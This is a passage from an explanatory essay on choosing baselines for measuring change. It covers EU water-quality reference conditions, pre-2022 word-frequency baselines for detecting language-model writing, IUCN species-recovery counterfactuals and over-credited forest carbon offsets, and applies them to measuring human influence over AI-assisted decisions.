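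An organisation that tracks human influence could divide its figures in the same way. Suppose the share of a bank's lending decisions that a person could have changed starts at 90% and falls by 2% a year, which should bring it to 73.5% after ten years. That year, a software update removes the option to overrule a refusal in some branches, and the share drops to 66%. Of the 24 percentage points lost since the start, 16.5 come from the trend and 7.5 from the update. The branch managers could recover the 7.5 points within days by reversing the update. Addressing the trend would be up to the bank's directors or its regulator, who decide how many loan officers to employ and how much authority to give them.

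If nobody reverses the update, a baseline that follows recent years will gradually come to include the 7.5-point drop. The managers' figure will then return to normal, and only the comparison with the first year will still show the loss.

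## How do European water rules measure distance from an undisturbed state?

The first year of a record is a poor baseline if most of the damage came earlier. People had dammed, straightened and polluted many European rivers long before anyone counted the species living in them. The European Union's *Directive 2000/60/EC* (2000), known as the Water Framework Directive, therefore requires governments to compare each river, lake, estuary and stretch of coast with the state it would be in if people had hardly disturbed it. This is close to a counterfactual baseline, since it leaves out the effects of human activity. The Directive also sets a normative target, which allows a slight departure from that state. Governments had until 2015 to meet the target, or in most cases until 2027 if they could justify a delay.

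### From a river to a ratio

Water authorities first sort their waters into types, because a mountain stream and a lowland river would differ even if both were undisturbed. In the simpler of two permitted systems, a river's type depends on its region, altitude, geology and the area it drains. Three bands of altitude, four sizes of drainage area and three kinds of geology make 36 possible types in each region.

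For each type, the authorities then set reference conditions, the values they would expect with no more than very minor human disturbance. *REFCOND Guidance* (2003), written by experts from the member countries to help apply the Directive, says these conditions need not be pristine. A river that people use can still serve as a reference if the ecological effects are very minor, and the reference can be a present or past state.

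Biologists then survey the river's plants, invertebrates and fish. They compare each result with its reference value by calculating an ecological quality ratio:

$$\text{EQR}=\frac{\text{observed value}}{\text{reference value}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the river is close to its reference conditions, and a ratio near 0 means it is severely degraded. If biologists find 15 species of invertebrate in a river where the reference is 25, the ratio is 0.60. In practice, the calculation also includes how abundant the species are and how many of them are sensitive to pollution.

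Each country divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five classes. The boundaries in this table are invented, but the descriptions summarise the Directive.

| Class | Departure from undisturbed conditions | Lowest ratio | Fewest species, reference of 25 | Fewest species, reference of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | None, or very minor | 0.85 | 22 | 16 |
| Good | Slight | 0.70 | 18 | 13 |
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.50 | 13 | 9 |
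| Poor | Substantial | 0.30 | 8 | 6 |
| Bad | Severe, with much of the natural community missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 15 species and a reference of 25, the river is in moderate condition and misses the target. If the authority had based its reference on rivers that farming had already degraded, where biologists found only 18 species, the same river would score 15/18, or 0.83, and count as good.

If the reference sites have kept only a fraction $d$ of their natural species, every ratio is too high by a factor of $1/d$. Here $d$ is 18/25, so each ratio is 39% too high. A river could meet the target after losing 12 of its original 25 species, even though the correct reference would allow it to lose only 7. Pauly feared a similar mistake in recovery targets for fish.

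### Finding an undisturbed river

The safest way to avoid this mistake is to find sites that people have hardly disturbed. The European Union requires authorities that use this method to survey enough sites of each type to allow for natural variation. But these sites are scarce in crowded regions. In the Netherlands, Luxembourg and several other parts of Europe, more than 90% of surface waters are below good condition, according to the European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters*.

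Authorities can also use models, or combine models with surveys. Suppose rivers of one type lose two species for every extra milligram of nitrate per litre, and the cleanest river in the survey has 3 milligrams and 21 species. If the natural level is 1 milligram, a model would estimate the reference at 25 species. This estimate depends on the same relationship holding below 3 milligrams, where the survey has no data.

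Historical records and sediment can help check estimates of the undisturbed state. For example, algae remains in old layers of lake mud can show which species lived there before farming intensified. As with the ear bones of snapper, researchers have to assume they can interpret the old evidence correctly.

If none of these methods is possible, the authority may rely on expert judgement. This method is the most exposed to shifting baseline syndrome, since the experts may have seen only degraded rivers. If a species or other element naturally varies too much to set a reliable reference, the authority can leave it out of the assessment, but it must explain why in its published plan.

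Even experts visiting a site may not recognise that people have disturbed it. *Incorporating a palaeo-perspective into Andean montane forest restoration* reports that cleared tropical forest in the Americas takes over 50 years to regain its number of species and about 130 years to regain its structure. Its original mix of species may take centuries to return, if it ever does, so a forest could have as many species as it had before clearing but a different mix. This is a good reason for the Directive to require evidence of which species are present, as well as how many.

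### Making national scales agree

Countries survey their waters in different ways, so a ratio of 0.70 might indicate a healthier river in one country than in another. They align their scales through an exercise called intercalibration. Experts jointly choose sites near the boundaries between high and good status and between good and moderate status. Each country then applies its own method to the sites in its region that match its types of water.

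Suppose experts agree that a river is only just good, but one country's method gives it 0.70 and another's gives it 0.62. If each country sets its boundary for "good" at its own score, the river passes in both. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/721* (2024) contains the boundaries now in force.

This makes the national scales more comparable but not necessarily accurate, because experts who share a mistaken idea of a healthy river could agree on the wrong boundary. Pardo, Poikane and Bonne checked how consistently countries had defined their reference conditions and recommended ways to improve consistency. European countries have defined more than 1,000 types of river and 400 types of lake, but only a small proportion match the common types used in the exercise, which limits its coverage.

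### Waters with a different target

Some waters can't return to good condition unless people give up something important. A city that depends on a reservoir is unlikely to remove the dam. A government may designate a water body "heavily modified" if restoring it would significantly harm uses such as drinking water, shipping, electricity or flood protection. The government must also show that it can't reasonably obtain the same benefits by other means that are significantly better for the environment.

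The target for these waters is good ecological potential. Authorities estimate what could live in the water if the dam stayed but people took every measure to reduce its effects, such as building a passage for fish. Good potential allows slight changes from that estimate.

Suppose a river would have 25 species if undisturbed, but the best people could achieve with the dam in place is 16. If biologists find 12, the ratio is 0.48 against the undisturbed reference and 0.75 against the lower one. On the invented scale, using the lower reference changes the river's rating from poor to good.

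This lower reference seems a reasonable compromise, since a target that nobody intends to meet gives a river's managers little guidance. But it also leaves the dam's effects out of the measured loss and gives governments a reason to call a restoration impractical. Governments therefore have to publish their reasons for each designation and review it every six years. In 2019, national water directors endorsed the Common Implementation Strategy's *Steps for defining and assessing ecological potential*, guidance intended to make these lower references more comparable.

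### How many waters are in good condition?

According to the latest official figure, 39.6% of waters in the European Union were in good or high condition in 2021. The figure covers 25 of the 27 member countries, and the European Environment Agency assesses heavily modified waters by their potential. The previous figure, for all 27 countries, was 42.4%, but it would have been 40.5% without Finland and Hungary, which are missing from the new data. Most of the apparent fall therefore comes from the change in the countries covered.

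The agency describes the remaining fall of 0.9 percentage points as a continuing decline, but the European Union's *Ecological status of surface water* calls the share approximately stable over three planning cycles and warns that countries have changed their methods. Countries have also changed how they divide up their waters, reporting 116,812 water bodies in the first cycle and 108,892 in the second. A country that merged ten healthy streams into one water body would report nine fewer passes even though the streams were just as healthy. "Approximately stable" therefore seems the better-supported description.

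England still uses the same approach under its own regulations. In August 2026, 14.3% of its 4,658 surface waters were in good ecological condition, according to Envirotec's *Just 14% of England's surface waters achieve good ecological status* (2026).

### When the worst result decides

These low percentages partly reflect a rule that Government Technology's *EA using data to improve rivers and lakes* calls "one-out, all-out". A water body's overall class is the lowest class it gets on any relevant test. If a town builds a sewage works, the invertebrates downstream might improve from bad to good, but the river would still fail if a weir kept migrating fish out.

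In a 2025 report, the European Commission found improvements in the aquatic plants of lakes, but these did not raise the overall condition of the waters, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe's Water Resources Under Pressure With Most Surface Bodies Polluted, EU Says* (2025).

The rule also makes the result depend on how many tests an authority runs. Suppose a river is truly good on every element, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. If the errors are independent, the river has an 81% chance ($0.95^4$) of passing four tests and a 66% chance ($0.95^8$) of passing eight. Better monitoring could therefore make a country's rivers appear to get worse.

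But an average would hide more serious problems. A river with excellent plants and no fish could get a respectable score, and an authority might focus on whatever was cheapest to improve. Judging a river by its worst result is a sensible legal test of whether it is healthy, but a poor measure of whether it is recovering.

A 2026 amendment to the Directive keeps the rule but makes progress easier to see. Governments may, but need not, publish separate maps for biology, water chemistry and physical condition, and show how much each has changed since the last plan. The European Commission can also adopt common indicators of progress. Under the duty not to let waters deteriorate, a fall of one class in any single element now counts as deterioration, even if the overall class stays the same.

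### When the reference changes too

Climate change creates another problem, because it affects even rivers that nobody has dammed or polluted. Suppose warming reduces the number of species from 25 to 22 at reference sites and from 15 to 13 in a farmed river. The ratio between them falls only from 0.60 to 0.59, whereas it would fall to 0.52 if the river were still compared with the old reference of 25 species.

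Reference sites that warm along with other rivers act like a moving baseline for marine heatwaves, so here too an authority should publish two ratios, one using updated reference conditions and one using the old ones. The updated ratio shows what the authority could achieve by controlling pollution, and the old ratio also includes the effect of warming.

The same problem has affected research on Amazonian birds. Researchers found that birds that feed on insects on or near the ground had declined even in forest that seemed undisturbed. Climate change may be one cause. The researchers explain in a British Ornithologists' Union article that comparing damaged forest with today's intact forest will show a smaller effect than comparing it with historical conditions.

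### When nearby sites affect each other

A loss can look smaller than it is when the reference site has also been damaged, or when animals arrive at the damaged site being compared with it. Dellavalle, Devenish and colleagues (2026) surveyed birds in five West African landscapes, each running from forest into land that people had altered, and found evidence of both effects (*Shifting baselines increase the risk of misinterpreting biodiversity trends*).

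The smaller forests had already lost many of the birds that depend on forest, especially large or specialised ones, so comparing farmland with these forests understated the loss caused by clearing the land. The largest forests had the richest bird life, but the measured loss around them was also fairly small because more forest birds spilled over into the surrounding land. The researchers found the steepest loss around medium-sized forests.

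If an intact forest has 40 species and farmland on its own would have 10, the loss is 75%. If the forest has already lost half its species, the measured loss is only 50%, because 10 is half of 20. If the forest is intact but visiting birds raise the farmland total to 20, the measured loss is again 50%. A researcher could correct the error caused by visiting birds by surveying farmland further from the forest, as Dellavalle and colleagues suggest, but that would not correct the error caused by the forest's earlier losses.

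Five landscapes are too few to separate the effect of forest size from other differences between them, such as hunting. The researchers also suggest only as a possibility that the spillover comes from large forests producing surplus birds, which keep up numbers outside. But the study does show that labelling a site "forest" or "farmland" is not enough to make it a sound comparison.

### A ratio for human influence

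A similar ratio for a bank would divide people's influence over its decisions by their influence at comparable banks that AI has barely changed. Auditors would first sort institutions into types, because people had different amounts of influence at a village lender and an online card company before either used AI. They would then measure several elements separately, such as whether staff can overrule a decision and whether customers can get mistakes corrected. Auditors from different countries could test their methods on the same banks, as in intercalibration.

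Finding comparable banks would be the hardest part. Most American firms still report no use of AI, but firms in other industries, such as bakeries, are not a suitable reference for banks. The banks that avoid AI may also be unusually small or poor, which could distort any comparison with a world without AI.

AI can also change a bank that has never bought any. Suppose customers of the reference banks could once get 60 of every 100 wrong decisions corrected, but those banks cut their complaints staff to compete with cheaper AI-run rivals, and the figure fell to 40. If customers of an AI-run bank can get 30 corrected, the ratio is 0.75 against the reference banks today and 0.50 against their earlier condition.

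Influence could also spread in the other direction, as the forest birds did. An AI-run bank might hire loan officers who learned their judgement at traditional banks and can still tell when the software is wrong. The AI-run bank's score would then depend partly on institutions that are disappearing, and the score could fall years after the last of them closed.

The water rules also treat the undisturbed state as the best one, so their ratio stops at 1. If a bank used AI to explain its decisions better and corrected 50 mistakes where the reference banks corrected 40, its ratio would be 1.25, and auditors would have no reason to treat this as damage.

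If auditors want reference banks, they will need to record them soon. Ecologists in the Soundscape Baselines Project are already recording the sounds of some of the remaining intact forests before such places become harder to find (Mongabay, *How sound can reveal what satellite images miss*, 2026). Auditors could similarly document how a sample of banks that use little AI handle loans and complaints, including which outside software and credit scores they rely on. In 2046 these records would show what such banks were like in 2026, but not how they would have changed by then without AI.

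## Is there a usable reference year before AI?

Records that auditors start making in 2026 come too late to show how much influence people had before AI. The most obvious earlier date is 2022. *Delving Into PubMed Records* notes that the chatbot ChatGPT launched on 30 November of that year. That makes 2022 the last year before most people had access to a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can write more of it. It is also recent enough that many surveys and company records from that year still exist, and their definitions are much the same as today's.

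### Word counts from before the chatbots

The strongest support for 2022 comes from written text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated how many scientists had used a language model on their abstracts, the short summaries at the top of research papers. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and worked out what share of each year's abstracts contained each word. If $p$ is that share, the share they expected in 2024 was

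$$q_{2024}=p_{2022}+2\max(p_{2022}-p_{2021},\,0).$$

Suppose 10% of abstracts contained a word in 2021 and 11% in 2022. Continuing that rise of one percentage point a year gives an expected share of 13% in 2024. If the actual share is 18%, the excess is 5 percentage points. If a word was becoming rarer, the formula uses its 2022 share as the expected share instead of projecting a further fall, so the estimated excess is cautious.

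"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already common, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that scientists had used a language model on at least 5.2% of abstracts. Combining words detects more of these abstracts. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that scientists had used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

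The team also ran the calculation for earlier years, to see how much vocabulary normally changes. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one point. The Covid-19 pandemic produced large excesses, but almost all were in words about the pandemic, such as "lockdown". In 2024 the excess words were mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in any paper, so a new research topic is an unlikely explanation. The years before 2023 are a good baseline for text because the ordinary variation was small and the later change was far outside it.

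The 13.5% is a minimum, because a chatbot can edit an abstract without leaving any of these words in it. Country estimates ranged from about 5% in the United Kingdom to about 20% in China and South Korea, but native speakers may just be better at noticing and deleting the odd words. The method also can't show which abstracts a chatbot edited, or distinguish scientists who used one from those who had picked up its vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues suspect that the second group is much smaller.

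Two members of the team returned to the problem in a follow-up. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for authors who would have used the telltale words anyway. Let $\beta$ be the share of papers that a language model helped to write, $h$ the share of unaided papers that contain a telltale word, and $m$ the share of aided papers that do. The observed share is then

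$$q=(1-\beta)h+\beta m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta=\frac{q-h}{m-h}\ge\frac{q-h}{1-h},$$

because $m$ can't be more than 1. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. The excess is 17 points, and dividing it by 67% gives a minimum of 25%.

With a large enough set of words, nearly every aided paper should contain at least one, so the minimum should be close to the true value. Using this approach, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of a language model in December 2025. Their figure for abstracts in 2024 was 31%, more than twice the earlier estimate. They used only open-access papers, but they attribute the gap mainly to the earlier method underestimating use. Estimates of change can therefore differ widely even when they share a baseline.

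The baseline also gets less reliable with age. Holzwarth and colleagues extended the 2018–2022 trend to 2025, and they accept that the extrapolation becomes "more tenuous" over time, since people may copy the chatbots' style or deliberately avoid it. Suppose 95% of papers contain a telltale word and the old trend predicts 50%. The formula gives 90%. If unaided authors have since picked up the vocabulary and 70% of their papers contain such a word, the correct answer is 83%. That error is tolerable, but by 2040 it could be much larger, and there may be few unaided authors left to check against.

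Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of human influence, because a scientist who asks a chatbot to correct her grammar counts the same as one who lets it write her conclusions.

### Steel from before the bomb

People who archive text from before chatbots often compare it to steel from before 1945. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen, so after the first nuclear test in July 1945, radioactive traces in the atmosphere ended up in new steel. Physicists with very sensitive detectors therefore sought older steel, often from ships. Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* describes a shielded room that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built from the hull of the battleship USS Indiana.

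The comparison works fairly well for text. Robyn Speer maintained wordfreq, a database of word frequencies in over 40 languages, but stopped updating it because AI had "polluted the data". Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’* reports that Speer doubts anyone has reliable information about how people have used language since 2021. Speer's last clean year is therefore one year earlier than Kobak and colleagues', though both dates come before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

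The comparison with steel made before nuclear testing works less well as a guide to the future. Fallout declined after a treaty banned most atmospheric tests in 1963, and new steel is now clean enough for most purposes. Manufacturers can also make especially clean steel to order and measure how radioactive it is. Nobody can test as reliably whether AI wrote a paragraph. Text collected in 2022 also becomes a worse guide every year to how people would write without AI, whereas a steel plate from 1940 still blocks radiation as well as it ever did.

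The biggest problem in tracking human influence is that software took over different decisions at different times, so there is no clear starting date as there is for nuclear fallout.

### What software already decided in 2022

American lenders were scoring applicants statistically by 1977, when federal rules against discrimination in lending set standards for scoring systems. In 1989 Fair Isaac introduced the FICO score, a general-purpose credit score that any lender could buy. In 1995 the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released programs that assessed whole applications automatically.

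Share trading changed later. In January 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, cited estimates that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for at least half of trading in American shares. On 6 May that year, share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators traced the crash to an investment fund that was using an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The fund had set the program to keep pace with trading volume regardless of price.

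Google News began choosing its headlines by software, without human editors, in 2002. Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006 and made a ranked version the default in 2009. Twitter began ranking posts by default in 2016. In January 2012, researchers at Facebook reduced the number of happy or sad posts that 689,003 users saw for a week, and found that the users' own posts changed very slightly to match. The experiment shows that software was already choosing what people read and could influence what they wrote.

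A 2022 baseline treats the older systems as normal. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the indicator is for. The baseline suits an indicator of what chatbots and their successors have changed, because a comparison with 1988 would also include the effects of the older systems. But if the indicator is meant to show how much influence people have lost to software altogether, a 2022 baseline will miss most of the loss in some sectors.

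Kulveit and colleagues say that people had already delegated some choices to algorithms in recommendation, trading and logistics, but that these were a small share of choices and individuals still guide most economic activity. If they are right, a 2022 baseline leaves out little earlier delegation for the economy as a whole, though it would still leave out a great deal for a stock exchange.

### The world before AI was not an ideal

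Many people had little influence before AI either, which is a more basic objection to using any past year as the reference. Until Congress banned the practice in 1974, an American bank could refuse a woman credit because she was married. Kulveit and colleagues give other examples, including the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying and advertising, and autocracies that need the public's acquiescence but not its approval.

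Influence was unequal in democracies too. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy between 1981 and 2002 with what people on average and high incomes wanted. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no effect on policy. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied in 2017 that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about 90% of these proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed.

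This reply shows that average citizens often got what they wanted, which matters a lot for their welfare, but it is weaker evidence that they had influence. If a government follows the rich, and the rich want the same things as everyone else, average citizens will get what they want only until the rich change their minds. The cases where the two groups disagreed are too few to settle how much influence average citizens had, so researchers can't confidently measure it even for a well-documented country before 2002.

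None of this counts against the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment itself, since, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, even totalitarian states have depended on people who could refuse orders. The objection does mean that a figure for 2022 records only how much influence people had, not how much they ought to have. It also suggests recording separate figures for different groups, because a bank could restore its 2022 average for customer influence by listening only to its richest customers, without restoring what the others lost.

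### Series that are older than AI

Some indicators related to human influence go back decades, so researchers don't have to guess what happened before 2022. Since 1952, the American National Election Studies have asked respondents whether they agree that people like them have no say in what the government does. Roughly three in ten agreed in 1952 and four in ten in 1968. AI could not have caused that rise, so answers can shift this much for other reasons, such as an unpopular war.

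The question measures only perceived influence, and the series has gaps and breaks. The researchers added the option "neither agree nor disagree" in 1988, and the main survey now runs only in presidential election years, so it has no figure for 2022.

Labour's share of income, the part of an economy's earnings that goes to workers as wages and benefits, has not stayed constant at the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) found that it had fallen in most countries since the early 1980s and attributed about half of the fall to cheaper equipment, including computers. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013) estimated that about a third of the fall in the main American series came from the way statisticians split self-employed people's earnings between labour and capital.

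A two-point fall in the share after 2022 could come from AI, other equipment, trade or accounting. The share could also stay the same while workers lost their influence, for instance if a bank kept paying its loan officers full salaries to confirm whatever the software recommended.

Consumer spending has a similar weakness. Kulveit and colleagues take its share of American GDP, around 70%, as a sign that people's wants drive most demand, but a purchase counts the same whether the shopper compared ten products or took the first one an algorithm suggested.

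Expert ratings of democracy go back furthest. Varieties of Democracy, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, covers some countries from 1789. Experts answer detailed questions about elections, courts and the press, and a statistical model combines their answers, adjusting for how strict each expert is.

A shift in the standards of experts in general is harder to correct. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) found that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of the worldwide decline in democracy that expert ratings had recorded over the previous decade, and suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. Researchers from the project replied that objective measures miss subtler methods of weakening democracy, such as intimidating journalists. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make it harder to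 find the effect of AI. The ratings could also miss that effect entirely, because a country might keep its free elections, independent courts and high score even if ministers approved laws that software had drafted and nobody had read.

These series can't isolate the effect of AI, but they show how much each indicator varied without it. An analyst can use them to check whether a later change is unusual, as Kobak and colleagues did with the years from 2013 to 2019.

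### One date, several dates or a period

A single date is the easiest to explain and allows comparisons between sectors, but those comparisons can mislead. The figures in this invented example are the percentage of decisions that a person could have changed.

| Sector | Before its own automation | 2022 | 2036 | Remaining, compared with 2022 | Remaining, compared with the sector's own date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
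| Lending | 95 (1988) | 60 | 45 | 75% | 47% |
| Share trading | 98 (1990) | 35 | 30 | 86% | 31% |
| Choice of news | 95 (2001) | 50 | 30 | 60% | 32% |

Share trading has kept the most human influence of the three when measured from 2022, but the least when measured from its own earlier reference date, because most of the loss happened before 2022. A regulator who saw only the 2022 comparison might conclude that trading needed the least attention.

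Separate dates correct this, but choosing them takes more judgement. If the share for lending had already fallen to 80% by 1995, an analyst who chose that year would report that 56% of people's influence remained instead of 47%. The analyst could defend the choice on the grounds that automated mortgage decisions only became widely available then. The older the date, the more an analyst must rely on whatever case files and job descriptions have survived. An overall index would also compare the present with a combination of conditions that never existed at the same time, such as lending in 1988 and news in 2001.

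One compromise is to use a period with a stated range, as climate scientists do when they measure warming from 1850–1900. For human influence, 2015–2019 seems a better choice than 2022 alone because it includes a presidential election year and comes before the pandemic, which disrupted work, public services and government spending. Five years of data also show how much an indicator ordinarily varies.

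Suppose the share for lending averaged 63% over those years, ranged from 61% to 66%, and is 45% in 2036. It has then fallen by 29% from the average, or by between 26% and 32% depending on which year is the baseline. That range leaves out any decline before 2015, so for lending the analyst should also publish the comparison with 1988, with its own, probably wider, margin of error. For text, where the change came suddenly and earlier records are plentiful, the years up to 2022 are good enough on their own.

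## Can human influence be compared with a world without AI?

Even a perfect record of 2022 would not show how much of a later change AI had caused. Suppose customers of a bank could get 60 of every 100 wrong decisions corrected in 2022, but only 40 in 2036. Between those years, the bank introduced AI and also closed half its branches to save money. If the closures alone would have reduced the figure to 50, AI accounts for 10 of the 20 corrections lost.

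Separating the two causes matters because changing the software won't restore what customers lost through the closures. An analyst needs a counterfactual baseline to separate them, but nobody can observe a 2036 without AI, so the analyst has to find a substitute.

### Finding a stand-in

The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides where people use AI. The bank could toss a coin for each loan application to decide whether the officer sees the software's recommendation. The two sets of applications should then be alike on average in every other way. This works only if officers follow the coin toss and if seeing recommendations for some applications doesn't affect how they decide the rest. An officer who learns the patterns in the software's recommendations may start applying them to applications that come without one.

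Where people already use AI, researchers can withhold access from some of them for a while. The researchers then have to assume that these people work as they would have if they had never used AI. This assumption is doubtful for an officer who has relied on software for five years. She may be out of practice at reading accounts, and the colleague who used to advise her may have left.

Researchers can also use staggered adoption, when organisations start using AI at different times. Suppose a bank branch adopts AI in 2027, and the share of decisions that a person could have changed falls from 80% to 50% over the next year. The share falls from 70% to 64% over the same period at a branch that won't adopt AI until 2029. The estimated effect is a fall of 30 points minus 6, or 24 points. This assumes that the first branch would also have lost 6 points without AI, which would be wrong if head office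 had chosen that branch to adopt early because its loan officers were about to retire.

If no single organisation is a good match, researchers can combine several into a synthetic control. They take organisations without AI and choose weights $w_j$, which add up to 1, so that the weighted average reproduces the adopter's history. If $Y_{jt}$ is the value for organisation $j$ in year $t$, the estimate for the adopter without AI is

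$$\hat{Y}_t=\sum_j w_j Y_{jt}.$$

For example, suppose human influence at a bank was 80% for years before it adopted AI, while it was 70% and 90% at two banks without AI. The equally weighted average of those two banks is also 80%, so it can serve as a synthetic control. If the two banks later fall to 60% and 84%, the synthetic control falls to 72%. If the first bank is then at 50%, AI has reduced its human influence by 22 points, provided that the average would have kept matching the bank had it not adopted AI and that AI has not affected the other two banks.

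Without a comparison group, researchers can only extend the earlier trend, as Kobak and colleagues did with word counts from before 2023. They must assume that nothing other than AI would have changed its direction.

### A palm tree with and without conservation

Conservationists already run a system that reports both a historical baseline and a counterfactual. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, also has a Green Status of Species, which scores how far a species has recovered. Assessors map where the species lived before people greatly reduced its range, normally using 1750 as the date, and divide that range into parts. They give each part 0 points if the species is absent, 3 if it is present, 6 if its population there is viable, and 9 if it is also functional, meaning that it plays its full role in the ecosystem.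 If $W_s$ is the number of points for part $s$ and there are $N$ parts, the score is

$$G=\frac{\sum_s W_s}{9N}\times 100.$$

Assessors calculate this both for the species as it is now and as it would be if nobody had tried to conserve it since 1950. IUCN (2020) calls the difference the conservation legacy and expects most assessments to rely on inference, because few conservation projects were set up to allow a proper comparison.

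Grace, Akçakaya and colleagues (2021), in *Building robust, practicable counterfactuals and scenarios to evaluate the impact*, use the Round Island bottle palm as an example. Its entire wild range is one island of less than 2 square kilometres off Mauritius. The palm was once abundant, but its numbers collapsed after people introduced goats and rabbits in the early nineteenth century. The island became a nature reserve in 1957, and conservationists removed the goats by 1978 and the rabbits by 1986.

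In 2019 the palm was present but not viable, which gives it 3 of 9 points, or 33%. To estimate its score without conservation, Grace and colleagues used counts of 87 plants in 1975 and 26 in 1986, a decline of about 10% a year. At that rate, fewer than one plant would have been left by 2019. They therefore judged that the palm would be absent without conservation and score 0%, which makes its conservation legacy 33 percentage points.

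They also checked for other explanations. Neither rainfall nor storms had become more favourable since 1986, and the number of seedlings rose sharply once the rabbits were gone. Some protection was already in force during the decline, so without any conservation it might have been faster. But the result depends on how the decline is extrapolated. If it had slowed to 5% a year, about five plants would have survived until 2019, so the palm would count as present with or without conservation and its legacy would be zero.

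The two baselines can give opposite impressions of the same history. *A global indicator of species recovery* (Akçakaya, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) averaged the scores of 165 species. The average fell from 64% in 1950 to 45% in 2020, which looks like a failure of conservation. But the researchers estimate that it would have fallen to 30% without conservation, so conservation prevented 15 points of a 34-point fall. The sample was not representative, and the uncertainty range for the 2020 score alone runs from 36% to 55%.

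The people who make these estimates are often conservationists, who may hope to find that conservation worked. Organisations can also use a good result to attract funding, as Young, Akçakaya and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating past and future contributions of conservation programs to species recovery*. Sellers of forest carbon credits have a more direct financial interest in the counterfactual.

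### When the seller sets the baseline

A forest carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the atmosphere. Companies buy credits to offset their emissions. Under a scheme called REDD+, developers typically predict how much forest would disappear without their project and receive credits for the difference between this prediction and the actual loss. If a developer predicts a loss of 1,000 hectares and the forest loses 400, the developer can sell credits for 600 hectares. But if similar forests without a project lost only 450 hectares, the project saved 50, and the developer has sold twelve times as many credits as it should have.

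West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, checked such predictions at 26 project sites in Africa, South America and Cambodia. They built a synthetic control for each site from areas that had faced similar deforestation pressure. Only six sites showed some evidence of reduced deforestation, generally by less than their developers claimed. For the 18 projects with enough published data to compare credits, the developers' predictions implied 89 million credits by 2020, but the synthetic controls supported only 5.5 million, or about 6%. West and colleagues also compared existing projects with places that became projects later, and again found no significant average reduction.

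Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) objected that the study covered too few projects to support its conclusions. Verra certifies these credits, so it isn't neutral, but others criticised the study too. *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) reports mistakes in the data and calculates that correcting them would raise the share of justified credits by 62%, but only to about 10%.

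Later research also suggests that many projects reduced deforestation, but by far less than their baselines implied. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. They linked 35 million of 228 million credits, about 15%, to real reductions, according to Asianet Newsable. Wood Central's *REDD+ Credits Oversold 11-Fold, but Four in Five Cut Deforestation* (2026) describes a synthesis of six evaluations, led by the Cambridge researcher Tom Swinfield. It found that 44 projects had received almost 11 times as many credits as they had earned, although four in five had reduced deforestation.

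West and colleagues suggest three reasons. Some developers may have made honest but poor forecasts from alarming past trends. Baselines also tended to stay fixed for ten years, even if the causes of deforestation changed. In Brazil, for example, government policies sharply reduced deforestation after 2004, and projects with baselines from before then probably took credit for some of the improvement. Finally, developers may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits.

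A developer can do this without lying, because several past periods and comparison areas may be defensible and the developer can choose the ones that produce the most credits. Nobody can later prove the prediction wrong by observing the forest as it would have been without the project. Buyers who want cheap offsets have little reason to complain.

West and colleagues propose that government agencies should set baselines for whole regions. Developers could then no longer choose their own baselines, though a government that hoped to attract money for its forests might also prefer a generous one. Swinfield's team argues in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* that independent assessment is critical but insufficient, and that someone also has to check each project afterwards against a credible counterfactual. Even then, West and colleagues warn,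 a developer could have the comparison forest damaged to make the project look better.

People who estimate the effect of AI on human influence could face similar temptations. A company that sells lending software will look best if the counterfactual assumes that loan officers were losing their discretion anyway. A union that opposes the software would prefer to assume that the officers would have kept it, so neither the company nor the union should set the baseline.

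### Programmers who won't work without AI

Randomised trials leave less room for such choices, because researchers observe the comparison group instead of predicting it. But the trials need people who are willing to be in the comparison group. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble finding such people when it tried to repeat a trial with programmers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. The 246 completed tasks took two hours on average, and most of the programmers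 recorded their screens as they worked.

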